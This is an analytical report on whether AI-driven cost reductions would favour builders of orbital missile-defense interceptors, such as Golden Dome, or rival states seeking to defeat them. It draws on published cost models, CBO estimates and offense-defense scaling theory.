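# Does AI speed up the means of defeating orbital missile defenses as much as the defenses themselves?

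## What is being compared, and why does it matter which side AI helps more?

An orbital missile defense is a fleet of satellites carrying small rocket-propelled vehicles, each of which destroys a nuclear missile or its warhead by flying into it. These satellites are called space-based interceptors. The United States explored the idea in the 1980s under President Ronald Reagan and dropped it because of technical and political difficulties. It revived the idea in January 2025 as part of Golden Dome, a program to shield the whole country from missile attack. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) calls these satellites the program's most contentious element. They would have to form a vast constellation that does not yet exist (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

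AI could make orbital missile defense more feasible by lowering its cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research and development could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A state with savings on that scale might afford enough interceptors to stop a nuclear attack. But getting missiles past a defense is also engineering work, and AI could make that cheaper too. The AI speedup factor, meaning how many times cheaper or faster a task becomes with AI, therefore has to be estimated separately for building defenses and for defeating them.

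Writers on this subject use "attacker" and "defender" in opposite senses. In most writing on missile defense, the attacker is the state that fires the missiles. In writing on nuclear first strikes, the attacker is the state that strikes first and then relies on its defense to intercept any missiles fired in retaliation. Pimpale uses both senses in one article. His "attacker" builds the interceptors, but in his explanation of costs the "attacking nation" builds the missile and the "defending nation" buys the interceptor. To avoid confusion, this report calls the state that builds the orbital defense "the builder" and the state that wants its missiles to get through "the rival."

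### How a long-range missile flies

A long-range ballistic missile flies in three phases, and each poses a different problem for an interceptor. The durations below come from a War on the Rocks analysis in favor of canceling the US interceptor program. The Atlantic Council, which wants better homeland defenses, describes the problems of the first two phases similarly.

In the boost phase, the missile's motors burn and it accelerates. For modern solid-fuel missiles, this lasts less than three minutes. The missile is large, its exhaust is bright, and all its warheads are still on board, so a single hit destroys them all. But before an interceptor can set off, sensors must detect the launch and a person or a machine must decide to respond. The time from launch until the interceptor sets off is the release time. If the release time is one minute, the interceptor has less than two minutes to reach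 a target that is speeding up and climbing away.

Only a nearby satellite can do that. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every ninety minutes while the planet turns beneath them, so at any moment most of the fleet is over the wrong place. The absentee ratio is the number of satellites that must be in orbit for one to be within reach of a given launch site, and it is why every serious plan involves thousands of them. The Atlantic Council estimates that defending against an attack of fifty to one hundred missiles would take thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors.

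The midcourse phase begins when the missile releases its warheads, which can happen within seconds of the motors stopping. The warheads then coast through space for 30 to 45 minutes, long enough for interceptors along the whole path to take part. But the missile can release decoys with the warheads, and because space has no air to slow the lighter objects, they all travel together. The defense has to tell the real warheads from the rest, a task known as discrimination. The United States already has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California for midcourse defense, and orbital interceptors could add to them. According to the War on the Rocks analysis, tests of the existing system have yet to demonstrate a solution to discrimination, so more interceptors would have the same problem.

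The terminal phase starts when warheads re-enter the atmosphere and lasts about 30 seconds, so ground-based defenses can protect only small areas. Orbital interceptors have no obvious role in this phase. The US program has identified needs for interceptors against boosting missiles, warheads in midcourse, and hypersonic glide vehicles, which are weapons that fly at great speed inside the atmosphere and can change course.

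### What the rival can do about it

The rival has three main answers, apart from simply building more missiles.

Attackers use decoys to exploit the midcourse phase. One missile can carry many decoys, and each convincing one either draws off an interceptor or forces the defender to find a better way to tell warheads from decoys.

A missile whose motors burn out sooner leaves less time for a boost-phase intercept, so fewer satellites are close enough to reach it and the defender needs more of them in orbit. A maneuvering warhead changes course after release, so the defender can't calculate in advance where to intercept it. According to the Atlantic Council, Russia and China are already fielding highly maneuverable weapons, so this countermeasure doesn't depend on a breakthrough in AI.

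The remaining way to defeat an orbital defense is to attack its satellites. Unlike a ground-based interceptor in a silo on a guarded base, an orbital one follows a predictable path, repeatedly passes over the rival's territory, and cannot be hidden. General Stephen Whiting, who commands US Space Command, has listed jamming, cyberattacks, ground-launched missiles and orbital weapons among the capabilities that China and Russia are developing, as reported in Eurasia Review's *China Developing Space-Based Weapons That Threaten US National Security, Pentagon Says*. The United States has such weapons too, and its military confirmed in September 2026 that it had placed some in orbit, without describing them. A nuclear explosion in space could disable whole satellite networks at once. German media reported in late 2026 that NATO intelligence services believed Russia intended to launch a nuclear-armed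 satellite, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. NATO officials have not publicly confirmed this, and Russia denied developing such a weapon in 2024.

### Second strike and decisive lead

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked. If two hostile states both have weapons that can survive a first strike, whichever attacks first will be devastated in return, so neither has reason to start. This situation, called mutual assured destruction, has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s.

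Disarming a nuclear power in a single strike is extremely hard. According to Pimpale, the striking state would have to find and sink the missile submarines, find the mobile launchers, and score nearly direct hits on hardened silos, all at roughly the same time and before the other government launches on warning. Any failure leaves the rival with missiles it can use to retaliate. Missile defense matters because it only needs to stop the missiles that survive the first strike, so a better defense allows a less thorough strike.

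Even this smaller task is demanding. According to the War on the Rocks analysis, a single Russian submarine carries 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. If the builder destroyed everything except that submarine and then intercepted nine in ten of its missiles, one or two would still get through, carrying about six to twelve nuclear warheads. There is no agreed threshold for unacceptable damage, and a government bent on striking might set it higher than its citizens would. Still, a defense that would look excellent by the standards of other weapons could fail to remove the rival's deterrent.

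If a defense removed the other side's ability to threaten unacceptable damage, the builder would have a decisive lead, which the literature often calls a "decisive strategic advantage". Pimpale uses the narrower term nuclear primacy, the ability to carry out a disarming strike without retaliation. The builder might never have to fire anything, because a state that could win a nuclear war with tolerable damage to itself could prevail in most crises by threat, and its rival would know that. Whether AI could bring any state to that point is disputed, but the stakes explain why a difference in engineering speed that would merely shift market share in a civilian industry gets so much attention here.

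### Golden Dome as the working example

President Trump started the program on 27 January 2025 with the White House's *Executive Order 14186* (2025), "The Iron Dome for America". He told the Secretary of Defense to plan a shield against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", including large numbers of space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept. This was a sharp change. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that under the missile defense reviews of 2019 and 2022, the United States sought to stop attacks by rogue states and accidental or unauthorized launches, and relied on its own nuclear weapons to deter Russia and China. Trump's order also made it policy to guarantee a secure American second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A shield that worked as the order describes would protect that ability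 while denying it to other countries.

The program's present aim is much narrower. General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who runs it, said in a speech on 17 September 2026 that its first priority was to deter "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike meant to kill or cut off a country's leaders before they can order a response. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the speech as the first time a Pentagon official publicly explained how the order might realistically be carried out. The first stage, due by 2028, ties together mostly existing systems. The second, due by 2035, would add technology that is not ready, such as directed-energy weapons.

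Russian and Chinese planners may see a shield against small attacks as a threat to their deterrents, even though it appears to leave them intact. The attacks classed as small in the War on the Rocks analysis include a "ragged retaliation", the few missiles that a country manages to launch after a first strike. On paper, a system large enough to stop twenty North Korean missiles could also stop the remains of a larger arsenal. That would require the system to work, which is doubtful according to the same analysis, and the first strike to have gone almost perfectly.

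The orbital interceptors are still at the prototype stage. In April 2026 the Space Force awarded 12 firms contracts worth up to $3.2 billion, and tests in orbit are due by 2028. The contracts are a prize competition with four milestones. For the first, firms had to show that they could pass data from sensors to interceptors and that their propulsion worked, though not every firm had the same task. For the second, they must fly their systems, starting in 2027, and put an interceptor at a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds earns $126 million, and the first gets another $40 million. Production contracts would come later, if Guetlein's office judges a full constellation feasible.

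In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first milestone. On 30 November Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that defense officials had since dropped several firms from parts of the competition because of weak results at that milestone (CNA, *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). SpaceX lost its place in the group writing control software but may still compete to build hardware. Funding has also become less certain. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) reports a 2027 request of $17.5 billion through a special budget bill and only about $400 million in the ordinary budget. By November the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee was warning that the program might lack adequate funds (El Cronista, *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*).

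Outsiders also know little about what the Pentagon intends to build. It has refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office, which is one reason official and independent cost estimates differ so much ($185 billion over ten years and $1.2 trillion over twenty, respectively). The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires an annual report with a threat assessment, a system design and a cost estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Until such details become public, any calculation about Golden Dome depends on an assumed design.

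The United States may not be the only country building orbital missile defenses. Reuters reported in early December, citing three unnamed people, that a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile in late October at a missile launched from Earth (The Korea Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, 2026). It is not known whether the projectile hit. The Pentagon has confirmed that China tested a space weapon, but its published statements do not describe the test as an attempted missile intercept, and a source had earlier told Reuters that the weapon belonged to a system for striking satellites. Both descriptions could be true, since a vehicle that can hit a missile in flight may well be able to hit a satellite. One country can therefore build orbital missile defenses while also developing ways to defeat a rival's.

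### Three meanings of a symmetric speedup

The claim that AI will help both sides equally can mean three different things, which the cost-exchange ratio helps to separate. This ratio is what the builder of a defense must spend to cancel each dollar its rival spends on getting through. In Pimpale's simplified example, a $10 million interceptor stops a $1 million missile, so the ratio is ten to one against the builder. The example ignores the absentee ratio, which would make the builder's position worse.

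The claim that AI helps both sides equally may mean that AI cuts the cost of building a defense by the same factor as the cost of defeating one. This could be false even if both states used identical AI. Suppose AI cut the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $1 million and the cost of a missile from $1 million to $500,000. An interceptor would then cost twice as much as a missile, instead of ten times as much. AI may not help with decoys, rocket motors, satellite production and tracking software to the same degree, so each needs its own estimate.

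The claim may instead be about states, meaning that the builder and its rival have equally good AI. Pimpale warns about a world in which they don't. He imagines the builder's interceptors falling from $10 million to $100,000 each while the rival's missiles stay at $1 million, which would make an interceptor a tenth the price of a missile. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a roughly tenfold one. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the builder would still have to pay for the absentee ratio, the number of interceptors needed in orbit for each one within range.

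Or the claim may mean that the defenses and the means of defeating them will be ready at the same time. Two states with equal AI, working on tasks that AI speeds up equally, can still finish at different times if one starts late. Golden Dome's published schedule runs from the 2025 order to completion in 2035, which gives Russia and China about ten years to prepare a response. If AI let a builder finish in two years, and a rival needed three to notice the project, decide on a response and build it, the rival would be exposed for a year.

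These three inequalities would last for different lengths of time. A difference between tasks persists as long as the technology stays the same, and it favors whichever state is building the defense. A gap in AI lasts until the weaker state catches up or obtains comparable systems. A gap in timing closes once the rival's countermeasures are ready, but it could still be serious because a first strike takes only hours. If the builder were willing to strike, one year of exposure would be enough.

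## How far does the contest favor the missile side before AI enters it?

AI would change an existing cost-exchange ratio, so it is hard to judge a given speedup without knowing that ratio. In the most detailed public model, the defender pays about $1 billion to put enough interceptors in orbit to stop one more Chinese silo-based missile. China almost certainly pays less than that for the missile, though how much less depends on prices it does not publish.

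### How many satellites one missile ties up

The absentee ratio depends on how far an interceptor can fly before the missile's motors stop. If a missile burns for 190 seconds and the builder needs 30 seconds to launch an interceptor, the interceptor has 160 seconds to fly. At 4 kilometers per second, it covers 640 kilometers. The area within that distance is only about 0.4% of the band of the Earth that the satellites circle, so the builder needs about 250 satellites to have one within reach. Because the reachable area grows with the square of the distance, halving the flight time means the builder needs about four times as many satellites.

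Foreign Policy Research Institute researchers Sam Lair, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein built their September 2026 model on this relationship, which they took from a 1990 paper by the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller. Their results correspond to this formula:

absentee ratio = 4R² × sin(L) ÷ (r + v × t)²

Here R is the radius of the Earth, L is the highest latitude that the satellites must cover, r is the radius of the missile field, v is the interceptor's speed, and t is the burn time minus the release time. The size of the constellation is the absentee ratio multiplied by the number of missiles launched together. (The study's text describes a division at this step, but its tables multiply, as they must if more missiles are to require more interceptors.)

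The researchers chose Hami for their Chinese case. It is the densest of China's three new silo fields, with 110 silos inside a radius of 25 kilometers, and the Pentagon expects the silos to hold solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 family. The researchers had not seen a full burn of a DF-31, so they assumed a burn time of 190 seconds, close to the 186 seconds in Russian data for the Topol, another solid-fuel missile. They assumed that each satellite weighs 715 kilograms and costs $1.3 million to build. They based launch costs on SpaceX's commercial price for a Falcon 9 rocket, about $4,200 per kilogram. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so about a fifth of them need replacing every year.

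Stopping the 110 Hami missiles takes 27,319 interceptors, given a 4 km/s interceptor and a 30-second release time. Starlink, the largest constellation in orbit, has about 10,500 satellites. The interceptors would cost $117.7 billion up front and $23.5 billion a year to sustain. For each missile, that is about 248 interceptors, $1.07 billion up front and $214 million a year.

The researchers ran the same calculation for a small North Korean base and a field of Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat. The table gives their results for the same interceptor speed and release time, along with the cost per missile calculated from those results.

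| Target | Missiles | Seconds from launch to last useful hit | Interceptors | Up-front cost | Up-front cost per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean mobile missiles | 4 | 100 | 5,646 | $24.3 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Chinese silos at Hami | 110 | 190 | 27,319 | $117.7 billion | $1.07 billion |
| Russian Sarmat silos | 34 | 345 | 2,646 | $11.4 billion | $0.34 billion |

The North Korean missile is hypothetical. The researchers gave it a 100-second burn to show how much burn time matters and did not claim that North Korea could build one today.

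The Sarmat row makes the defense look better than it is. The Sarmat burns liquid fuel and probably carries about ten warheads, which it releases over a period after its motors stop. The researchers allowed the interceptor to arrive up to 100 seconds into that period, by which time most of the warheads would have been released. If the interceptor must hit before the motors stop, the formula gives about 5,500 satellites and $700 million per missile. One sentence in the study gives the cost of an anti-Sarmat constellation with two interceptors per missile as about $4 billion, but the study's table implies about $23 billion.

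Faster interceptors do not solve the builder's cost problem. At 8 km/s the Hami constellation shrinks to 7,094 satellites, but each weighs more than five tonnes, mostly because of its rocket motor and propellant, and the total cost rises to $170.7 billion. The cheapest option with a 30-second release time is 6 km/s, at $112.2 billion, assuming a faster interceptor costs no more to make than a slower one.

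Most of the model's simplifications favor the builder. It assumes that every interceptor hits, reaches full speed at once and has no backup, so a builder that wanted two shots at each missile would have to double everything. The researchers describe their $1.3 million satellite cost, which comes from a 1991 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, as the extreme low end. Brilliant Pebbles was a Reagan-era plan for small orbital interceptors that the United States canceled in 1993. The kill vehicle on a current ground-based interceptor, the part that hits the target, cost about $60 million in today's money. The launch price is the main assumption that works against the builder, since SpaceX's own cost for a Falcon 9 flight may be as low as $857 per kilogram.

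The $1.07 billion figure applies to a missile that the rival adds to the same field and fires with the others. A missile launched from a different continent, or an hour later, would face different satellites and might require no new ones. But the rival chooses where to put its missiles and when to fire them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Realistic Expectations for Golden Dome by 2028* lists concentrated volleys and the adversary's control over timing among the program's hardest problems. China's other two fields hold 210 more silos, and the Hami constellation would run short if China fired from two fields close enough together to face the same satellites.

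### What the rival pays for one more missile

US prices roughly bound the cost of a missile and silo. The SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched US Navy interceptor, costs nearly $30 million according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. It is far smaller than an intercontinental missile and needs no silo, so $30 million is a crude floor.

The top of the bracket comes from the Sentinel, the next American silo-based missile. Bryan Clark says in *Golden Dome*, an article written with Henry Sokolski, that the Pentagon is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a force of 400. That is at least $200 billion, or $500 million per missile. The total also covers development, and the program is 81% over budget, so one more missile from a running production line should cost much less.

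Compared with $1.07 billion, these prices give a cost-exchange ratio between two to one and 36 to one against the defender. If a Chinese missile and silo cost $100 million, an illustrative figure and not a published one, the ratio would be about eleven to one.

The cost ratio gets worse for the defender over time. Ground-based interceptors can last 20 years or more, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), and a missile in a silo should last about as long. Over that period, the defender would have to buy its constellation four times, at a total of about $4.3 billion per missile, excluding both sides' operating costs. The rival may also be able to draw off interceptors without a real missile, by using a cheap, unarmed booster with rudimentary guidance, one of the countermeasures in the Foreign Policy Research Institute study.

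### The CBO and Pentagon estimates

The CBO's figures are much higher. Its *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of a defense along the lines of Trump's order at $1.2 trillion. The orbital interceptors account for $743 billion of that, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, which quotes the CBO study at length. The 7,800 interceptors would be enough to engage ten missiles at once with two shots at each. The CBO expects a satellite to cost $22 million on average and last five years, so the United States would have to buy about 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit for two decades.

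That is 780 satellites per missile, and about $17 billion per missile for the first constellation alone, roughly sixteen times the figure for Hami. The CBO counts about three times as many satellites per missile, partly because it assumes two interceptors must be within reach of each target, and it assumes each satellite costs about five times as much. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an American Physical Society figure of up to 1,600 interceptors for a single North Korean missile, close to the 1,412 in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's fast-burning North Korean case.

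The two estimates also differ in how much of the cost is launch. In the Hami case, launch makes up about 70% of the cost, because it combines a very cheap satellite with today's commercial launch price. The CBO combined an expensive satellite with a launch price of $500 per kilogram, which it thinks new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship can achieve, so launch is less than 5% of its total. With the CBO's $22 million satellite, the 248 interceptors needed for one Hami missile would cost $5.5 billion. With the $1.3 million satellite and the CBO's launch price, they would cost about $410 million. Most of that difference comes from the price of the satellite, which is uncertain because nobody has yet mass-produced an interceptor satellite.

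The CBO thinks the Pentagon's $185 billion total covers a shorter period than the CBO's own estimate. It also thinks the Pentagon is planning a smaller system, paying for parts of it from other budgets, or both. For example, the military services might buy some interceptors with money from their own missile accounts. The two totals therefore don't cover the same things. "We did not estimate the cost of [the DOD] system at all," David Mosher, the CBO's director of national security analysis, told senators on 29 September (MeriTalk's *Sen King*).

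The shorter period explains only part of the gap. At $22 million each, the first 7,800 satellites would cost about $172 billion, nearly all of the Pentagon's $185 billion, before any spending on new ground-based interceptors, radars or tracking satellites. The Pentagon must therefore intend to buy far fewer orbital interceptors than the CBO assumed, get them far more cheaply, or pay for them from outside that budget. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* also identifies orbital interceptors as the largest source of the difference.

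The Pentagon might not buy any orbital interceptors. General Guetlein has said that he will not go ahead with them if he cannot get them at an acceptable cost, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. He also told senators in April that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work over the long term, as El Cronista reported. The Cipher Brief's *The Costly Illusion of the Golden Dome* quotes a program strategy statement describing the same approach as "economically untenable". The program's leadership and its critics therefore agree that the cost-exchange ratio favors the attacker.

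### The case that orbital interceptors can pay for themselves

In the best-known argument on the builder's side, Canavan and Teller claimed in *Nature* in 1990 that Brilliant Pebbles would be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that the builder could add interceptors more cheaply than the Soviet Union could add missiles. They proposed a trial constellation of 100 for $1 billion. They assumed that their target, the Soviet SS-18 missile with ten warheads, would release its last warhead 600 seconds after launch.

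Given that assumption, their conclusion is reasonable. With 600 seconds, a 30-second release time and the 6 km/s interceptor that Canavan and Teller had in mind, the formula above gives only about eleven satellites per missile. The designer of Brilliant Pebbles claimed that each would cost $2.7 million to $3.5 million in today's money. At that price, eleven would cost less than $40 million and would offset a missile carrying ten warheads.

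But the defense does not have 600 seconds to stop an SS-18. The Foreign Policy Research Institute researchers estimated the missile's burn time at 245 to 264 seconds, based on a Russian space rocket that uses the same first two stages. By 595 seconds, the missile has already released nine of its ten warheads. If the interceptor has to arrive before the motors stop, the defense needs about 74 satellites per missile instead of eleven, at a cost of $200 million to $260 million. That might still be competitive against a missile as large as the SS-18. Against the missiles at Hami, the defense needs 113 satellites per missile with the same interceptor, and each satellite would weigh more than 1,800 kilograms, whereas Canavan assumed a 40-kilogram interceptor. Richard Garwin, a physicist who answered the 1990 paper in the same journal, added that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned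 even faster.

Recent supporters argue that space technology has changed since then. In *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, an Atlantic Council brief, Obering (2026) says that cheaper launches and advances in manufacturing, sensors, computing and AI have made a layered shield "far more feasible". He is right that launches are cheaper. The older studies behind the CBO's 2025 estimate assumed launch prices of about $10,000 per pound, and launch made up roughly two-fifths of their totals, which ran from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000 (Defense News, *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, 2025). The CBO's 2026 estimate includes almost no launch expense, but its total is still $743 billion. The Arms Control Association points out that launch prices are only one of the two main drivers of cost. The other is the size of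 the constellation, and cheaper launches do not reduce the absentee ratio.

Obering's better point is that orbital interceptors could do several jobs: thin out a large salvo, track the surviving missiles for ground-based defenses, and attack warheads during the midcourse phase, when far more of the constellation could take part. That would spread the cost over more targets, but midcourse attacks would bring back the problem of telling warheads from decoys.

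Some supporters propose a much smaller fleet. A former director of the Missile Defense Agency claimed in Fox News' *America's Golden Dome can't wait* (2025) that up to 2,000 linked interceptors could cost less than one piece of today's system. Booz Allen Hamilton, a defense contractor, proposed a constellation of the same size for about $25 billion. Even at that price, if each missile launched from Hami requires 248 satellites, the fleet could engage only eight, at about $3.1 billion per missile. The price is also doubtful. Booz Allen's satellites would weigh 40 to 80 kilograms, which is far too light according to David Wright, whose weight calculations the Foreign Policy Research Institute researchers used.

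*A Response to the Opponents of Space-Based Interceptors in Golden Dome* (Welborn, 2026) excerpts an article by Christopher Stone, who argues that critics misrepresent both what the CBO analyzed and what the Pentagon is pursuing. Mosher's testimony supports the first claim, since the CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate is not the price of the Pentagon's plan. But the cost per missile in the Hami case does not rely on the CBO, and a smaller constellation is cheaper because it stops fewer missiles.

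Guetlein has a different complaint, that outside estimators "just take the cost of a legacy system" (Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026)). The complaint would matter if new production methods could cut the price of a satellite by a large factor. But the CBO's $22 million is already about a third of what the existing ground-based kill vehicle cost, and even at the Foreign Policy Research Institute's far lower price, the builder still spends more than the attacker on any missile costing less than $1 billion.

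Clark and Sokolski object to using the cost-exchange ratio at all. Asked whether orbital defenses are cost-effective, they reply, "compared to what?" The harm from a few conventional missiles getting through a defense is tolerable, but the harm from a few nuclear ones is not, so the comparison should include the damage a defense prevents. The United States could also afford the Hami constellation, which would cost about $235 billion over ten years. That is roughly a quarter of the nearly $1 trillion that the CBO, in the figure Clark and Sokolski cite, expects the country to spend on nuclear forces in the next decade.

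This argument is right that a bad ratio does not make a defense worthless. A government that expected to lose a city would gladly pay $1 billion to stop the missile aimed at it. But the rival can respond by adding missiles. Doubling the number at Hami, at $100 million each, would cost China $11 billion, and the builder would have to spend another $118 billion to prevent the same damage as before. The damage prevented is therefore a good reason to build a defense only if the rival cannot add missiles in time.

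Clark and Sokolski also suggest that interceptors could protect American missile silos, so that the United States might need only half as many Sentinels. The ratio matters less for silos, because the defense can let some missiles through as long as enough American ones survive to retaliate. But halving a program that costs $200 billion to $300 billion would save only $100 billion to $150 billion, about the price of one Hami constellation, which would last five years.

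## If AI speeds up both sides equally, does the balance change?

If AI made interceptors and missiles cheaper by the same factor, the cost-exchange ratio would stay the same. Against the Chinese silos at Hami, the defender pays roughly eleven times as much as its rival if a missile and silo cost $100 million. But deterrence also depends on how many warheads get through and on what each state can afford, and an equal speedup changes both.

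### The break-even condition

Let k be the cost-exchange ratio before AI. Suppose AI makes the builder's work s_B times cheaper and the rival's work s_R times cheaper. The ratio becomes:

new ratio = k × s_R ÷ s_B

The builder breaks even when the new ratio equals one, which happens when s_B ÷ s_R = k. If both sides speed up equally, whether tenfold or a thousandfold, the ratio doesn't change.

In Pimpale's example of a $10 million interceptor and a $1 million missile, k is 10. A tenfold speedup for both sides lowers those costs to $1 million and $100,000, so the ratio is still ten to one against the builder. If only the builder's costs fall, by the hundredfold he imagines, the interceptor costs $100,000 and the ratio becomes one to ten in the builder's favor. If the rival then gets a tenfold speedup, its missile also costs $100,000 and the two sides are even. The rival can therefore match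 the builder's costs with AI that helps it much less than the builder's AI helps the builder.

Pimpale's forecast that AI could invert the ratio assumes that the rival's costs do not change. He makes the same assumption in his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, where he says AI multiplies how much a state can produce, so that an arms race increasingly favors the state with better AI. He does not claim that equally good AI on both sides would favor the builder.

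### The speedup a builder would need at Hami

The table applies the break-even condition to Hami, using the Foreign Policy Research Institute model and the same illustrative $100 million for a missile and silo. Each row changes one assumption about the builder's costs.

| Assumption | Builder's cost per missile | Speedup needed if the rival gets none | Speedup needed if the rival's costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|
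| Launch at $500 per kilogram | $0.41 billion | 4 | 8 |
| Launch at today's commercial price | $1.07 billion | 11 | 21 |
| Two interceptors for each missile | $2.14 billion | 21 | 43 |
| One interceptor, replaced for 20 years | $4.3 billion | 43 | 86 |
| Satellites at $22 million, the Congressional Budget Office's figure | $5.5 billion | 55 | 110 |

The price of the missile matters just as much. At today's launch price, the speedup needed is anywhere from 2 to 36, depending on where the cost of a missile and silo falls in the range given earlier.

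If the builder got the full tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts and China saved nothing, stopping one more Hami missile would cost about $107 million, almost the same as the missile's assumed price. But the builder would need two interceptors per missile to allow for misses, and that alone would raise the cost to about twice the missile's price.

The rival can also choose how to spend its money, so k should be based on its cheapest way of using up an interceptor. If China could draw off an interceptor with an unarmed booster costing $20 million, the ratio would start at 54 to one instead of 11 to one. AI might therefore help the rival a great deal by making just one of its options very cheap, even if it did little for most of the others. The builder can choose among designs too, but its fleet has to cope with whichever option the rival picks.

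### Missiles the rival already owns

Equal speedups cancel out only for weapons that neither side has bought yet. China dug the silos at Hami at today's prices. If they all hold missiles, at $100 million each, China has already spent about $11 billion on the field. Covering it with interceptors would cost $118 billion today. After a tenfold speedup on both sides, it would cost $11.8 billion, so the defender could cover the whole field for about what China paid.

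China could restore its position by buying another 110 missiles for $1.1 billion, at the new price of $10 million each. The defense's builder would then have to spend another $11.8 billion to counter them, so the cost ratio for new weapons is still about eleven to one. But until China bought those missiles, it would be worse off than before either side had AI. An equal speedup therefore reduces the value of an existing arsenal and helps whichever side spends first.

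### A constant leak rate

A government deciding whether to risk a nuclear war cares about how many warheads would land on its cities, and the cost-exchange ratio does not measure that. If a defense stops 95% of incoming warheads and the rival launches 1,000, 50 get through. If both sides use cheaper production to build ten times as many weapons, and the defense still stops 95%, 500 get through. The cost-exchange ratio and the interception rate are the same in both cases, but the damage is far greater in the second.

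The standard work on this effect, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), examines what happens when both sides of a conflict increase their investment in the same proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the balance depends on how much both sides have already spent, and objected to definitions that treat it as one fixed ratio. They argued that if a state needs $3 million to defeat a defender that has spent $1 million, it often doesn't follow, as the usual definition implies, that $6 million will defeat a defender that has spent $2 million.

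Their missile example is a salvo fired at a warship, which defends itself with its own missiles. The side firing the salvo, which they call the attacker, corresponds to the rival here. The expected number of hits is:

hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors, which the defender divides evenly among the missiles. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If P is 0.95, Q is 1 and each missile faces one interceptor, the formula gives the 50 hits from 1,000 missiles and 500 hits from 10,000 described above. As long as D ÷ A stays the same, hits rise in proportion to A.

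The formula can also be turned around to show what the builder would need to keep hits at some fixed number H:

D = A × ln(Q × A ÷ H) ÷ ln(1 ÷ (1 − P))

If the rival goes from 1,000 missiles to 10,000, the builder has to go from 1,000 interceptors within reach to about 17,700 to hold expected hits at 50. Because the builder's force has to grow almost eighteenfold while the rival's grows tenfold, a builder that had reached break-even on cost would need a speedup about 1.8 times the rival's to keep the expected damage constant. For interceptors in orbit, the absentee ratio multiplies both of the builder's totals.

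This penalty is moderate because each extra interceptor assigned to a missile cuts the leak by another factor of twenty. But the formula holds only if interceptors miss independently of one another. A decoy that fools one interceptor may well fool the next, and then a second shot achieves little. The builder could not then make up for the leak by buying more of the same interceptor, however cheap AI made it.

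### Where equal growth favors the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that equal growth can sometimes hurt the side trying to get through. Their clearest example is the search for undiscovered software vulnerabilities. Suppose a system contains ten, an attacker and a defender each search at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 usable vulnerabilities. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten.

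The defender wins in the end because the number of vulnerabilities is finite. The same happens in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, because a border has a limited length and a large enough army can hold all of it. Both models show what Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling, because the defender can eventually cover every route of attack.

They doubted that missile defenders could ever do so. A ship would have to surround itself with enough interceptors to block every path, and the interceptors would get in each other's way and might destroy one another. They concluded that missile defense probably has "purely offensive scaling."

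Interceptors have far more room in orbit than around a ship, so crowding is a weaker objection there. But an orbital interceptor destroys itself when it hits, so each additional missile still uses up another interceptor, however large the fleet. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought saturation more plausible for defensive drones, partly because one drone might deal with several attackers in turn. An orbital laser that can fire repeatedly could do the same, though such weapons are not ready.

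Their result also covers only some of what AI might do. They distinguish technology that increases the quantity of weapons from technology that changes how the weapons perform against each other. The scaling result applies if AI makes today's interceptors and missiles cheaper, because that increases their quantity. Better decoys or more accurate interceptors would change P, and then equal growth in numbers would no longer determine which side gains.

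### Later work on the offense-defense balance

Later papers have mostly applied this framework to AI and cyberattacks, so their conclusions apply to missiles only by analogy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) accepts that missiles probably favor the offense. It adds that the underlying balance may matter most when a technology nears its performance ceiling, because better AI then gives little or no advantage. If interceptors and missiles both neared their physical limits, a builder with better AI could no longer rely on better designs, and the outcome would again depend on cost and numbers.

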